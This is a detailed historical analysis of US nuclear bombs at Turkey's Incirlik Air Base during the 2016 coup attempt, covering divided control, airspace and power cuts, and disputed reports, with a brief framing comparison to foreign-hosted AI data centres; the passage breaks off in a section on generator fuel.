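# US nuclear weapons at Incirlik during Turkey's 2016 coup attempt, and what they suggest about foreign-controlled AI compute

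## The bombs, the base and who controlled what

On the night of 15 July 2016, part of the Turkish military tried and failed to overthrow President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's government. By the best outside estimate, the United States then had about 50 nuclear bombs in Turkey, all in underground vaults at Incirlik Air Base in the south of the country. Turkish authorities arrested the base's Turkish commander for his alleged part in the plot and left the base without mains electricity for nearly a week. Specialists have disagreed ever since about how much danger the bombs were in.

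Much of the disagreement arises because control was divided. The United States owned the bombs, guarded them and held the codes. Turkey owned the base around them and could close its gates and airspace and cut off its power. Control can be divided in a similar way when AI data centres are in one country but need another country's permission to run. How far the comparison holds depends on exactly who controlled what at Incirlik.

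### The B61 and nuclear sharing

The bombs were B61s, which are gravity bombs: an aircraft drops them, and they fall to the target without an engine. A B61 is about 12 feet (3.7 metres) long. *U.S. Nuclear Weapons in Europe* (Kristensen, 2005) listed three versions that were probably in Europe at that time, each with four settings for explosive yield. The settings range from 0.3 kilotons, available on all three versions, to 170 kilotons on the B61-3, which is more than ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The version in Europe today is the B61-12, which has a guided tail.

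American nuclear warheads first arrived in Europe in 1954, and gravity bombs reached Turkey in February 1959. At the peak in 1971, the United States had more than 7,000 nuclear weapons in Europe, according to *Nuclear weapons sharing, 2023* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2023). In the early 1990s, the United States began to withdraw all of them except 700 gravity bombs, which it cut to 480 by 2000 and about 180 by 2007.

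Woolf (2016), in *U.S. Nuclear Weapons in Turkey*, a briefing for the US Congress written less than three weeks after the coup attempt, gives two reasons for keeping any of the bombs. They deter attacks on allies, and they help to hold NATO together. The second, political reason has always weighed heavily for Turkey. During the Cold War, Turkish policymakers worried that Washington would not risk a Soviet strike on American soil for Turkey's sake. They wanted the weapons in Turkey as physical symbols of the Western commitment, as WMD Junction's *Turkey and the Backpack Bombs* explains. That symbolism made the bombs awkward to remove, which is part of why they were still there in 2016.

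Under nuclear sharing, the United States stores bombs in allied countries, and some of those countries supply aircraft and crews to drop them. In peacetime the bombs stay in American custody, held and guarded by American personnel. At Kleine Brogel in Belgium, for example, a US squadron looks after bombs meant for Belgian F-16s. The squadron would hand them to Belgian crews only in a war, after NATO's Nuclear Planning Group had given political approval and the US president had authorised release. Kristensen and colleagues call it a common misconception that one country simply hands its weapons, or the authority to launch them, to another. NATO describes American "control and custody" of the weapons as absolute.

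American control of the weapons was much looser in the early years. NATO's stockpile plan of December 1957 gave the United States custody on paper, but when members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured the storage sites in 1960, they found that some allies could have launched weapons on their own. The committee's staff were particularly worried about Turkey, where the army had just staged a coup. According to declassified records published by the National Security Archive (2019), a research group in Washington, the staff told State Department officials that officers staging a coup could get hold of poorly guarded American weapons. They also said that NATO's supreme commander, General Lauris Norstad, had twice almost ordered the weapons out of Turkey during the coup. Norstad denied this, saying that officers had only checked that the routine evacuation plans were up to date.

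The committee's findings led President Kennedy to pause new deployments, and its recommendations led to the permissive action link (PAL), a lock inside the weapon that prevents arming without an authorisation code. So American officials were considering the risk of a Turkish military coup, among other dangers, shortly before they began putting locks on the bombs.

American custody also matters legally, because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty bars nuclear-armed states from transferring nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone else. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote the relevant articles together in the 1960s, and worded them to leave NATO's existing arrangements in place while denying West Germany control of nuclear weapons. But Russia has more recently accused NATO of breaking the treaty. That accusation would be much harder to answer if American custody lapsed at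 a host base.

### A nuclear base without bombers

Incirlik is the only base in Europe that stores American bombs without also hosting the aircraft that would carry them. *Upgrades At US Nuclear Bases In Europe Acknowledge Security Risk* (Kristensen, 2015) reports that Turkey has declined American requests to base a fighter wing there permanently, and one of the base's own *Fact Sheets* confirms that the American wing has no permanently assigned US Air Force aircraft. To use the bombs, the United States or another ally would have to fly in aircraft, load them and take off again, or first ship the bombs to another base.

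Sources disagree on whether Turkey's own aircraft have a nuclear role. Woolf writes that Turkey maintains no nuclear-capable aircraft. But the US Air Force told Congress in 2010 that Turkey used its F-16s for a nuclear mission, and Kristensen and colleagues still list Turkey among the countries that contribute aircraft, in a reserve role. Both accounts can be roughly right, since some Turkish F-16s may have kept a nuclear role on paper in 2016, though the bombs at Incirlik were by then for American jets.

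Nuclear-capable aircraft did visit Incirlik. In 2015 Turkey began to let the US Air Force fly strikes from the base against targets in Syria, and some of the F-16s that took part came from Aviano in Italy, whose squadrons have a nuclear role. Turkey had agreed to their presence for the Syria campaign, not for a nuclear mission.

### Where the figure of 50 comes from

The US government does not officially confirm that it keeps nuclear bombs at Incirlik or say how many, and NATO does not name the countries that host them. The figure of 50 comes from Hans Kristensen, who directs the nuclear information project at the Federation of American Scientists, a research organisation that tracks nuclear arsenals. News reports and commentators have mostly repeated his number. Woolf, writing for Congress, attributed the figure of about 50 to "unofficial reports".

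Kristensen reached his estimate largely by subtraction. His 2005 report put 90 bombs at Incirlik, 50 for American aircraft and 40 for Turkish ones. Those 40 had earlier been kept at two other Turkish bases, Akıncı and Balıkesir, with 20 at each. The US Air Force moved them to Incirlik when it withdrew its support squadrons from those bases in 1996. Around 2005 it shipped them back to the United States, according to Kristensen's 2019 article for the Federation of American Scientists, *Urgent*, which leaves 50. The number of vaults provides a rough check. Each vault holds up to four bombs but normally contains about two, and satellite images from 2015 showed 21 shelters with vaults inside the new security fence, which suggests between 40 and 50 bombs.

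This work is careful, but nobody outside government has counted the bombs, and outside estimates have been badly wrong before. Kristensen's 2005 report found that independent estimates from the late 1990s were only a third to a half of the true number of American bombs in Europe, because analysts had believed rumours of cuts that never happened. His team's later figures for Incirlik are lower than 50. For July 2016, "about 50" is the best available estimate, and it would make Incirlik the largest store of American nuclear weapons in Europe, with a quarter or slightly more of the total.

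The presence of bombs at Incirlik is much less doubtful than their number. The Pentagon once released a history of its overseas deployments with most of the country names blacked out, but it left the list in alphabetical order, so researchers could place Turkey just above the United Kingdom. The subject has been public in Turkey since at least 2006. The Federation of American Scientists' *Turkish Parliament Debates US Nuclear Weapons At Incirlik Air Base* (2006) records that Şükrü Elekdağ, a former ambassador to Washington, raised the figure of 90 bombs in parliament that year. In 2019 senior American officials discussed the weapons with *The New York Times*. Incirlik Air Base's *Fact Sheet Search*, an official list of units, even describes the finance squadron's mission as "enabling nuclear surety"; nuclear surety is the military's term for keeping nuclear weapons safe and under control.

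### Whose base it was

Incirlik belongs to Turkey. American engineers began building it in 1951, and the US Air Force and the Turkish General Staff signed a joint-use agreement in December 1954, according to Incirlik Air Base's *Fact Sheet Search*. A Turkish Air Force unit, the 10th Tanker Base Command, runs the base, and the American unit, the 39th Air Base Wing, is in effect a tenant. *39th ABW leadership greets new 10th Tanker Base commander* (Sikorski, 2014) reports that the wing's leaders welcomed a new Turkish base commander, Brigadier General Bekir Ercan Van, in October 2014. Van had served at Incirlik before as chief of operations. Police arrested him in July 2016.

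The US presence at Incirlik rests mainly on the Defense and Economic Cooperation Agreement of 1980, which merged earlier bilateral deals into one document. Reft (2023), in *Defense and Economic Cooperation Agreement guides U.S., Turkish partnership at Incirlik*, describes how it works from day to day. Turkey owns the areas and buildings it provides for the Americans to use. The Americans declare certain imports to the Turkish authorities and use Turkish supplies and labour as far as possible. A Turkish-led team inspects the American wing's compliance every year. The Turkish installation commander is responsible for overall base security.

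In 1987 the US secretary of state, George Shultz, and the Turkish foreign minister, Vahit Halefoğlu, extended the agreement allowing the American presence to December 1990. After that, it would renew each year unless either side gave notice at least three months before the year ended. These terms are in the United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement Between the United States and Turkey Supplementing and Extending the Agreement* (1987). In 2016, Turkey could therefore have ended the American presence lawfully by giving notice and waiting for the agreement to expire.

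The bombs come under a separate set of secret agreements. Kristensen described the types of agreement in 2005. An atomic stockpile agreement between the two governments covers how weapons enter the country, who has custody of them, how they are kept safe and secure, and how the United States would release them for use. A service-level agreement between the two militaries sets out detailed procedures for this and divides the responsibilities. Another agreement covers the exchange of atomic information.

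Very little of this is public for Turkey. One public piece is Warren and Zorlu's *Defense* (1959), an exchange of notes in which the American ambassador proposed, and the Turkish foreign minister accepted, that the two governments would "agree on the details of arrangements" for bringing modern weapons, including atomic ones, into NATO's forces. The notes do not give those details. Outsiders, including both sides of the later debate, therefore cannot check what the stockpile agreement requires of Turkey during a coup or a power cut, or whether it gives the United States a right to fly the bombs out whenever it likes.

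### The layers of control in July 2016

Control over each bomb came in layers, from the lock inside it to the roads leading to the base.

| Layer | What it consisted of | Who held it in July 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Code | The authorisation code for the PAL in each bomb | United States |
| Vault | WS3 storage vaults in the floors of aircraft shelters, with their alarms and controls | United States |
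| Guards and inner fence | US security forces inside a double fence around 21 shelters | United States, though Turkey had contracted for the fence |
| Outer perimeter and gates | Entry to the base as a whole | Turkey |
| Runway and airspace | Permission to land, take off and cross Turkish territory | Turkey |
| Electricity | Mains power from the Turkish grid | Turkey |
| Supply routes | Roads, customs, and much of the local labour and goods | Turkey |

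American control gave way to Turkish control roughly at the inner fence, but published accounts conflict over who was responsible for security there. In *Warning Bells Around Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Europe*, written within days of the coup attempt, Lunn writes that the US Air Force has custody of the weapons and maintains the vaults, while the host nation controls perimeter security and access. Woolf writes that US forces were responsible for the security of the shelters inside the perimeter. Most likely there were two perimeters. Lunn was describing European storage sites in general, and at most of them a small American squadron lives on an ally's base. Incirlik had an American wing with its own security force, which guarded the inner area, while the Turkish commander was responsible for the base around it. The agreements that presumably settle the question are secret.

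The airspace row deserves more attention than it usually gets. Unlike a base with its own bombers, Incirlik needed aircraft to fly in before anyone could use the bombs. Removing them also required aircraft from outside. The US Air Force authorises only one type of transport aircraft, the C-17, to move nuclear weapons, and only one squadron, based in Washington state, to fly such missions. American control of the inner layers could keep other people from using the bombs, at least for a while. But if Turkey closed the runway and the airspace, the United States could not use the bombs or bring them home without forcing its way in.

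American officials had faced this problem in 1975, when Turkey began to close down US military facilities after Congress stopped military aid over the Turkish invasion of Cyprus. The defence secretary, James Schlesinger, discussed the nuclear weapons with President Gerald Ford at the White House. According to the record published by the National Security Archive, Schlesinger said that to avoid a "nasty incident", Washington would first go to the Turkish government and say that there had been some mistake, and then get the weapons out.

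### The base before the coup

By the summer of 2016 the Pentagon already regarded Incirlik as a dangerous place to live. The base is about 110 kilometres from Syria, where a civil war had begun in 2011 and the jihadist group ISIS held territory. Inside Turkey, the state was fighting Kurdish militants. In September 2015 the Pentagon offered a "voluntary departure" to 900 family members of American personnel at the base. In March 2016 it reportedly ordered military families out of southern Turkey, most of them from Incirlik, because of the threat from ISIS.

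The bombs stayed at Incirlik, and the fencing around them was improved. In 2015 satellite images showed a new security perimeter under construction around 21 of the 25 shelters that had vaults. Kristensen described it as a double fence 4,200 metres long, with lighting, cameras, intrusion sensors and a road for patrol vehicles between the two lines. It had five or six entrances, three of them for aircraft. A Turkish construction firm built it for the Turkish defence company Aselsan, under a contract with the Turkish defence ministry.

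Kristensen took the new fence as an indirect admission that the bombs had lacked proper protection for more than two decades. He was probably right about the years before 2015, though the fence alone does not prove it, since the danger around the base really had grown. He also had an internal US Air Force review from 2008, which found that "most" of the nuclear storage sites in Europe did not meet the Defense Department's own security standards, and a 2014 budget request that planned another $154 million across the sites to meet stricter standards. The new perimeter suggests that protection had improved by July 2016.

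In 2015, Kristensen said that the war in Syria and the conflict with Kurdish militants made Incirlik's security problems unique. He did not list the risk of a mutiny by Turkish officers, which congressional staff had worried about in 1960.

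## What happened at Incirlik between 15 July and early August 2016

The coup attempt began on the evening of 15 July 2016, when a faction of the Turkish armed forces deployed tanks, helicopters and warplanes in Ankara and Istanbul. It collapsed by the next day, after hundreds of thousands of civilians blocked the streets and loyal units took control. More than 250 people died.

### The tankers from Incirlik

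The plotters had their headquarters at Akıncı, an air base outside Ankara that had once stored American bombs. F-16s under their orders bombed parliament, the presidential complex and the headquarters of the police special forces, and flew over cities to intimidate the government's supporters. Tanker aircraft from Incirlik refuelled the F-16s so they could stay in the air.

Most of the detail about the tankers comes from Turkish prosecutors and pro-government newspapers. According to the indictment, as summarised in Timeturk's *Turkey* (2020), tankers that took off on the orders of General Van, the base's Turkish commander, carried out ten refuellings. Yeni Şafak, a pro-government daily, reported that Van told crews to ready seven tankers and that three of them flew. It also reported that he had sent staff home at three in the afternoon, using the heat as an excuse, and had told the crews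 he was relying on to talk face to face, not by radio or mobile phone. General Hulusi Akar, the head of the armed forces, ordered Turkey's airspace closed to warplanes that day. Van told the tanker crews to ignore radio calls from other units and speak only to him. The provincial governor, the chief prosecutor and the local army and gendarmerie commanders all telephoned him but could not change his mind.

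Some of this should be discounted, because the same Yeni Şafak article alleges that foreign intelligence officers had been visiting Incirlik disguised as tourists and that they discussed bringing in armed militias after the coup. But the flights are not in doubt. American accounts also describe a Turkish tanker leaving Incirlik that night to refuel the plotters' jets, and Van never denied that the tankers took off, though he disputed their purpose. He told investigators that the rebel jets were bombing everywhere and that the tankers went up to refuel the F-16s that were going to stop them.

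### The Americans that night

While the Turkish tankers were flying, American warplanes from Incirlik were on missions over Syria and Iraq. *Interviews Reveal Chaos at Incirlik on Night of Coup Attempt in Turkey* (Sisk, 2016) compiles accounts of the next few hours that officers and enlisted personnel at the base gave to *The Washington Post* and *The New York Times*. Colonel David Trucksa, who commanded the 447th Air Expeditionary Group, learned of the coup when a subordinate told him to turn on the television. The power went out while he was considering what to do if somebody attacked the base, and the control tower that was supposed to guide his aircraft home went dark. Emergency generators brought the tower back.

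Master Sergeant Derrick Goode banged on doors to wake people. By daybreak the base was on full alert and its personnel were sheltering indoors. Trucksa said they did this "because of the unknown".

A colonel with aircraft in the air learned about the coup from television while Turkish tankers from his own base were refueling the plotters' planes. The published interviews don't make clear whether any American at Incirlik understood at the time what the tankers were doing. Officials in Washington were no better informed. "The people we talk to just aren't picking up the phone," one Pentagon official said. The plotters were holding Akar, the most senior Turkish officer the Pentagon might have called. He later told Turkish media that they had held a gun to his head and tried to make him sign a proclamation against Erdoğan.

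For several hours that night, General Van, the officer in charge of Incirlik's runway and gates, was working against the Turkish government. Yeni Şafak reports that he was in the control tower, where he allegedly heard an order for loyal F-16s to take off against the rebels and did not pass it on. If that is right, American crews returning from Syria depended on a tower where a rebel general decided who could fly. An agreement with Turkey would not have helped them much at that point, because the Turkish government had lost control of the base.

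### Saturday and Sunday: the airspace closure

The government regained control of the base on Saturday 16 July and promptly closed it. Cook (2016), in *Pentagon press secretary comments on situations in Turkey*, announced that Turkey had closed its airspace to military aircraft, which halted air operations at Incirlik. He added that the US facilities there were running on internal power and that everyone seemed to be safe, although the Pentagon was still trying to account for all of its people in Turkey. The roads were also closed. The US consulate reported that Turkish authorities had imposed a security lockdown at the base, according to an Agence France-Presse story carried by NDTV (2016).

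Turkey justified the closure by saying that rebels might use the base again. Doğan Eskinat, a spokesman for the Turkish presidency, called it "a temporary measure out of consideration of the safety of our citizens". He said flights against ISIS would resume once the government was sure that nobody would use Incirlik for more attacks on civilians or on buildings like the parliament. Fortune's *U.S. Resumes Anti-ISIS Airstrikes From Turkish Base* (2016) carried his remarks to *TIME*.

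There is good reason to believe him. Tankers from Incirlik had refueled the rebel jets the night before, and if Yeni Şafak's count is right, four more were at the base, ready to take off. Eskinat admitted that a few people were still unaccounted for. A government that cannot tell which of its pilots are loyal has a reason to ground all of them. The closure also stopped American flights from Diyarbakır, another Turkish base, which suggests that Ankara was not singling out Incirlik or the weapons there.

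Whatever the motive, the Americans could not fly from their main base for the air war in Syria for about 24 hours. US Central Command, which ran the campaign against ISIS, shifted missions elsewhere. A defence official quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Flight Operations Resume at Incirlik, Diyarbakir* said that the campaign did not suffer, and the coalition carried out 12 air strikes in Syria and 11 in Iraq on one day that weekend. But the United States could not have removed its nuclear bombs from the base that Saturday without Turkish permission.

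Flights resumed on Sunday 17 July, "after close coordination with our Turkish allies", as Cook put it. Mains power stayed off for several more days. The date the lockdown at the gates ended is less clear.

### General Van asks for asylum

When Van realised that the coup had failed, he walked across the tarmac and asked the Americans for political asylum. They refused. Sisk reports that they told him Incirlik was Turkish soil and that the United States could do nothing for him.

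The story first came from a single anonymous source, whom *The New York Times* described as a person with knowledge of the matter. The Turkish newspaper Daily Sabah repeated it the next day in *US rejects asylum to Incirlik base commander detained for complicity* (2016). Later Turkish and American accounts agree with it. Timeturk adds that Van hoped to reach Germany, and that Turkish authorities seized him in the early hours of 16 July in the office of Colonel John Walker, who commanded the American wing.

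That last detail appears only in the Turkish account, and it is a little hard to reconcile with Goode's recollection. He said Turkish police occasionally drove onto the base over the following days to arrest someone, but never questioned American personnel or searched American facilities. The two accounts can both be true if Walker's staff let the police in or handed Van over, and either way the Americans gave him up without a confrontation.

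The Americans would have found it difficult to shelter the general whose tankers had refuelled the bombers. Turkey had closed the ways out of the base. That same weekend the Turkish labour minister, Süleyman Soylu, said he believed Washington was behind the coup, and many Turks would have seen American protection of the general as proof.

Reports from the weekend differ slightly on how many people the authorities arrested with him. The Los Angeles Times' *Top officers at Incirlik Air Base arrested in Turkey coup attempt* reports ten soldiers arrested, including Van. Fortune reports eleven and a police officer, and Daily Sabah reports Van and a dozen lower-ranking officers. Incirlik had lost its commander and around ten others within two days of the coup attempt.

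Van was tried with 474 other defendants in the Akıncı trial, which lasted three and a half years. On 26 November 2020, an Ankara court gave him 79 aggravated life sentences without the possibility of parole. According to Deccan Herald's *Turkey jails hundreds for life over roles in 2016 coup attempt*, 77 were for people killed in the attempt, and the other two were for trying to subvert the constitution and trying to assassinate the president. He was also sentenced to 3,901 years and six months for lesser charges. Bianet, an independent Turkish news site, also reported 79 life sentences.

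This verdict should be treated with some caution, but the evidence behind it was better than in most of Turkey's mass trials after the coup. Lawyers have criticised those trials, which convicted army cadets who had little idea of what was going on that night, and some of the Akıncı defendants said that they had been tortured in the first days after their arrest. But the judges in this trial heard recordings of pilots describing their bombing runs to the control tower and saw security footage of defendants walking around Akıncı with weapons, and they acquitted 80 people. A tanker pilot named Hızır Özyuva testified that Van had ordered him to refuel the jets. When prosecutors questioned Van, he said that he had been following orders himself but could not recall which superior had given them.

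Turkey's top appeals court later upheld the rulings on 430 defendants and overturned those on 39. Duvar English's *Top Turkish court upholds dozens of aggravated life sentences* does not name Van in either group. His part in the tanker flights still seems well established. The larger claims about him, such as the plotters' alleged plan to make him martial-law commander of Adana province, depend much more on the prosecution and on newspapers that supported it.

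### No report of an attempt on the vaults

No source found, whether American, Turkish or Russian, reports that anyone tried to break into the vaults or get past the inner fence on the night of the coup or in the weeks after it.

The lack of reports of any incident involving the bombs is fairly good evidence that none occurred, though not proof, because both governments avoid talking about them. Turkish prosecutors spent years gathering all the evidence they could against Van, and the charges listed in press reports concern the constitution, the president, deaths and unlawful detention, not the bombs. Pro-government papers were looking for links between the plotters and the Americans, and would hardly have withheld a story about rebels at the nuclear vaults.

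The closest thing to an exception is a passage in Yeni Şafak. It claims that before the coup Van held meetings with civilians, most of them businessmen, told them about aircraft hangars and arsenals, and took some of them to "secret" places on the base to show off his power. The paper does not identify its sources or mention American areas or nuclear weapons. Even if the story is true, Van could have shown his guests Turkish buildings.

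### Late July: accusations and a rally

By the last week of July, General Joseph Votel, the head of US Central Command, was saying that operations at Incirlik were back to normal, but relations between the American and Turkish governments had not recovered. Erdoğan had declared a three-month state of emergency, and the authorities had detained more than 13,000 people, Tilghman reported in *Thousands protest outside U.S. base in Turkey*. On Monday 25 July, the newspaper Yeni Şafak accused a retired American general, John Campbell, of orchestrating the coup attempt. Campbell, who had commanded NATO forces in Afghanistan until that spring, dismissed the accusation.

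On 28 July, Votel said that the coup attempt and the jailing of Turkish officers, some of whom had worked with the US military, could affect American operations against ISIS. Erdoğan took this as siding with the plotters. "Who are you? Know your place," he said on television the next day. Votel had to issue a statement denying any involvement in the coup.

On the day of Votel's remarks, protesters marched on Incirlik, chanted anti-American slogans and burned a US flag. Tilghman's headline puts the crowd in the thousands, while Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Incirlik Operations Continue Despite Anti-US Protest* reports hundreds, citing Yeni Şafak. The march was peaceful and did not interrupt flights.

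### Saturday 30 July: a siege or a security check?

Two days later, late on Saturday evening, Turkish police in armoured vehicles cut off access to the base, then restored it early on Sunday. Within hours, stories of a Turkish siege of an American nuclear base had spread around the world.

The stories began in the Turkish press, where the newspaper *Hürriyet* reported that police in the nearby city of Adana had been tipped off about a second coup. The Russian state outlets RT and TASS picked this up in *1,000s Turkish forces surround NATO’s Incirlik air base for ‘inspection’ amid rumors* and *Incirlik Air Base blocked amid rumors of another coup attempt* (2016). A similar version from the Turkish news agency İhlas reached American readers through Truthdig's *Turks Briefly Block Access to U.S. Air Base and Nuclear Bombs* (2016). Turkish and American officials described something much smaller.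 The fullest record of what they said is in *More protests at Incirlik as US-Turkey tensions ratchet up* (2016), from the US military newspaper Stars and Stripes.

| Account | Forces at the gates | Duration | Reason for closing them |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Hürriyet*, via RT and TASS | About 7,000 police (RT) or soldiers (TASS) | Two and a half hours, according to police | Tip-off about a new coup attempt |
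| İhlas, via Truthdig | 7,000 troops and police, with armoured cars and large trucks | Four hours | Intelligence pointing to a new coup plot |
| Ömer Çelik, Turkey's minister for EU affairs, via Stars and Stripes | No figure | No figure | A "general safety assessment" |
| US European Command, via Stars and Stripes | Turkish police, no figure | "A short time" | Precaution during a small, peaceful protest |

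The sources agree that Turkish forces closed the gates for a while, but they establish little else. The figure of 7,000 has no official confirmation. One outlet reported 7,000 police, another 7,000 soldiers and a third a mixture, which suggests that reporters copied the number from one another. The Pentagon later denied that police had surrounded the base and said that the crowd consisted of about 1,000 peaceful protesters. The 1,000 figure is also doubtful, because European Command had called Saturday's protest small, and it may refer to the larger rally on Thursday.

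The tip-off about a second coup is also unconfirmed. Çelik, who was in Adana, tweeted that nothing was wrong. The police may have received a false warning, which they would have had to take seriously two weeks after a real coup attempt.

The official explanations do not quite match either. European Command mentioned the protest, and Çelik mentioned an inspection. Qiu (2016), in *Trump campaign chair misquotes Russian media in bogus claim about NATO base*, a PolitiFact fact check, found that the Turkish authorities also said police were preparing for a visit by a senior American officer. These explanations are compatible, because police expecting an important guest the next morning, with a crowd at the gate, might well have closed the gate and checked the area. Both governments had an interest in playing down any scare, so their word alone would not settle the matter. Stronger evidence is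 that the guest, General Joseph Dunford, the highest-ranking officer in the American armed forces, landed at Incirlik on schedule on 31 July. The Pentagon would hardly have flown him into a base it thought was under siege or in the middle of another mutiny.

Clint Watts and Andrew Weisburd, two analysts who had been tracking pro-Russian accounts on social media, watched the rumour spread on Twitter, where many posts were about the bombs. Some users wrote that 90 warheads were at stake, and one wondered whether the trucks at the gate were big enough to carry them away. Watts and Weisburd called the episode a disinformation campaign in their Daily Beast article, *How Russia Dominates Your Twitter Feed to Promote Lies (And, Trump, Too)* (2016). In mid-August Paul Manafort, Donald Trump's campaign chairman, complained on CNN that the media had ignored a terrorist attack on a NATO base in Turkey.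 Qiu asked the Pentagon and NATO, and both said no such attack had taken place.

Some of the debunking also went too far. In *Disinformation*, his written testimony to the US Senate's intelligence committee, Watts (2017) stated that RT and its sister outlet Sputnik had launched false stories of terrorists overrunning Incirlik. RT's article does not mention terrorists. It reports the 7,000 police and the coup rumour, which it labels as unconfirmed, and quotes Çelik's denial. RT did exaggerate, and accounts that Watts linked to Russia spread the story with more than 4,000 tweets in 78 minutes, but the central claims came from Turkish journalists.

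On 30 July, Turkish police most likely closed the gates for between one and four hours because of a protest, an approaching visit and perhaps a false alarm. Nobody has established how many police were involved. "Siege" is therefore the wrong word, but even in the mildest account, Turkish police decided when people could enter or leave a base with about 2,500 American troops on it. European Command did not object, and described the police as offering security support.

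### Dunford's visit and the argument over Gülen

Dunford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, was the first senior American official to visit Turkey after the coup attempt. News reports differ on the day he arrived, but a photograph on DVIDS (2016), the US military's image service, shows him talking to a member of the Turkish Air Force at Incirlik just after landing on Sunday 31 July. On Monday he was in Ankara, where he met Akar and the prime minister, Binali Yıldırım, and toured the damaged parts of the parliament, according to another DVIDS caption. By Tuesday he was back at Incirlik, talking to American security forces after a field exercise.

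Dunford had come partly to ease tensions. Reuters' *U.S. General Seeks to Soothe Turkey Ties Strained by Coup Purge* (2016) describes how many Turks felt that the West had been slow to condemn the coup and quick to criticise the arrests that followed. Demonstrators protested against his visit outside the American embassy. Dunford strongly condemned the coup attempt and rejected the accusations against Campbell. He told reporters that he had deliberately avoided detailed discussions with Akar, who had been a captive two weeks earlier, and had instead asked about Akar's family.

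Dunford said his main purpose was to get assurances that operations from Incirlik could continue, and he came away satisfied. He said the United States would have "all the access we need" to Incirlik, Diyarbakır and other facilities for the fight against ISIS. This promise was fairly narrow, because it covered a campaign that Turkey had itself joined, and Dunford did not publicly mention the bombs. When reporters had earlier asked Cook whether it was wise to keep nuclear weapons in Turkey, he declined to answer. He said only that the Pentagon had taken the steps needed to ensure that "everything that we control in Turkey is safe and secure", which did not cover anything Turkey controlled.

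By 3 August, the base had a regular Turkish commander again. Brigadier General İsmail Günaydın, now in Van's old post, joined Colonel Walker that day to greet a visiting American general (Rumbaugh, 2016, *USAFE-AFAFRICA commander visits Incirlik*).

Dunford could not settle the quarrel over Fethullah Gülen, a Muslim cleric who had lived in Pennsylvania since the late 1990s. Gülen's movement ran schools, banks and newspapers, and had followers throughout the Turkish state. He had once been Erdoğan's ally, but the two had fallen out years before the coup attempt. Erdoğan accused him of organising it and demanded that the United States hand him over. Gülen denied any part in it. In 2017 the British parliament's Foreign Affairs Committee concluded that some of Gülen's followers had taken part, but found no hard evidence that Gülen himself had planned it.

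Washington treated Turkey's demand for Gülen's extradition as a legal matter, while the Turkish government saw it as a test of loyalty. John Kerry, the secretary of state, said on 17 July that the United States was still waiting for a formal request and would act on one that met the legal standard. On the eve of Dunford's talks, bne IntelliNews' *Top US general to hold talks in Ankara* (2016) reported that American officials wanted evidence of Gülen's involvement. Yıldırım had said the day after the coup attempt that any country standing by Gülen would be at war with Turkey. On 2 August, with Dunford still in the country, Erdoğan said that waiting six months or a year for an extradition would be "simply intolerable".

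Stars and Stripes reported that some analysts feared Turkey might make American access to Incirlik depend on Gülen's extradition. It did not report that Turkey had demanded this. But by then the Turkish government had shown that it could close the base's runway and gates, and an American court might refuse the extradition it wanted.

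## Six days without Turkish electricity

Turkey reopened its airspace to military aircraft after about a day but left Incirlik without mains power until the following Friday, so the base ran on generators. The outage was a rough test of how well an American garrison could cope when its host withdrew something it needed. The test was only partial, because Turkey let American aircraft land from Sunday onwards and some local deliveries also got through.

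### Six, seven or eight days

US European Command, which is responsible for American forces in Turkey, said in a statement carried by the U.S. Air Force's *Power restored at Incirlik Air Base* that the outage lasted from 16 to 22 July. Stars and Stripes reported that it began at about 7:30 on Saturday morning. But in *Interviews Reveal Chaos at Incirlik on Night of Coup Attempt in Turkey*, Colonel Trucksa describes the power failing while some of his aircraft were still in the air, apparently before daybreak, which comes at about 5:30 there in July.

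*Turkey Cuts Power to Incirlik Air Base, Suspends Military Flights* (Sisk, 2016) reports that officials in Washington were still saying late on Friday night that the coup had not affected Incirlik. Washington is seven hours behind Turkey, so this fits a power cut at 7:30 on Saturday morning, although the officials may not have heard about an earlier one. The power may have failed briefly during the night before the lasting cut in the morning, or Trucksa, recalling a long night some time afterwards, may have merged separate events.

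The Air Force's articles also give different lengths for the outage. The standard introduction to the "Lights Out" series, which the base's public affairs office published over the following months, refers to an "eight day" outage, but several articles in the series say that power returned after six. *Incirlik Commissary supports base during commercial power outage in Turkey* (Brink, 2016) says seven. The difference may just come from how the days were counted. Saturday morning, 16 July, to Friday, 22 July, is about six days, but it covers seven dates, or eight if the count starts on the night of the 15th.

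### Who cut the power, and why it stayed off

Erdoğan confirmed that the cut was deliberate. In the interview published as CNN's *FULL TRANSCRIPT*, he said the authorities had shut off electricity at every base in Turkey because aircraft in the plotters' hands could otherwise have taken off. He called the measure "temporary, until a second instruction", but did not say who had ordered it.

As with the airspace closure, his reason is believable for the first day but less so for the rest of the week. By Sunday, Incirlik was using generators and American aircraft were flying from it again, so the power cut could not ground anyone with a working generator and enough fuel. But the government was still arresting officers across the country, and it may have been in no hurry to make any air base easier to use.

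American officials said they did not know why the power was still off. On Monday 18 July Peter Cook, the Pentagon press secretary, left it to the Turks to explain "what led to the outage in the first place". The Turkish foreign ministry did not immediately answer questions about it, according to Stars and Stripes' *Incirlik relying on generators to power operations* (2016). By Tuesday officials still had no idea when or whether the power would return, according to the Associated Press report *Base in Turkey used for US-led missions still without power* (Baldor, 2016). American diplomats and officers were asking Turkey to restore it. The two countries' defence ministers spoke by phone that day about the importance of Incirlik, but the Pentagon refused to say whether they had discussed the electricity.

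Some outsiders suspected that Turkey was applying pressure. Steven Cook, a specialist on Turkish politics at the Council on Foreign Relations, suggested in CNN's *Turkey's Power Cutoff To Incirlik Air Base A Problem For Pentagon* that the Turks had cut the power partly "to demonstrate Turks have some leverage over the US". Ralph Jodice, a retired American general who had commanded NATO's air headquarters in İzmir, called the shutdown of places like Incirlik a "political decision" in Military Times' *Incirlik has power again but Turkey mission faces uncertain future* (2016). But the State Department's spokesman, Mark Toner, said he did not believe Turkey was keeping the power off on purpose, and defence officials told CNN they saw no evidence linking the power cut to Turkey's demand for Gülen's extradition.

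Nobody has identified anything Turkey asked for in return for restoring the electricity, which weakens the leverage theory. Turkey had also already reopened the airspace, and closing it had hurt American operations far more than the power cut did. Most likely, the government cut the power as a security measure and then did not treat restoring it as urgent. It may not have minded reminding Washington that the base belonged to Turkey, but there is no direct evidence of that.

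### Fuel for the generators

The "Lights Out" articles are the best source on how the base coped. They are public relations pieces that praise everyone involved, but the airmen they quote also admit to shortages and gaps.

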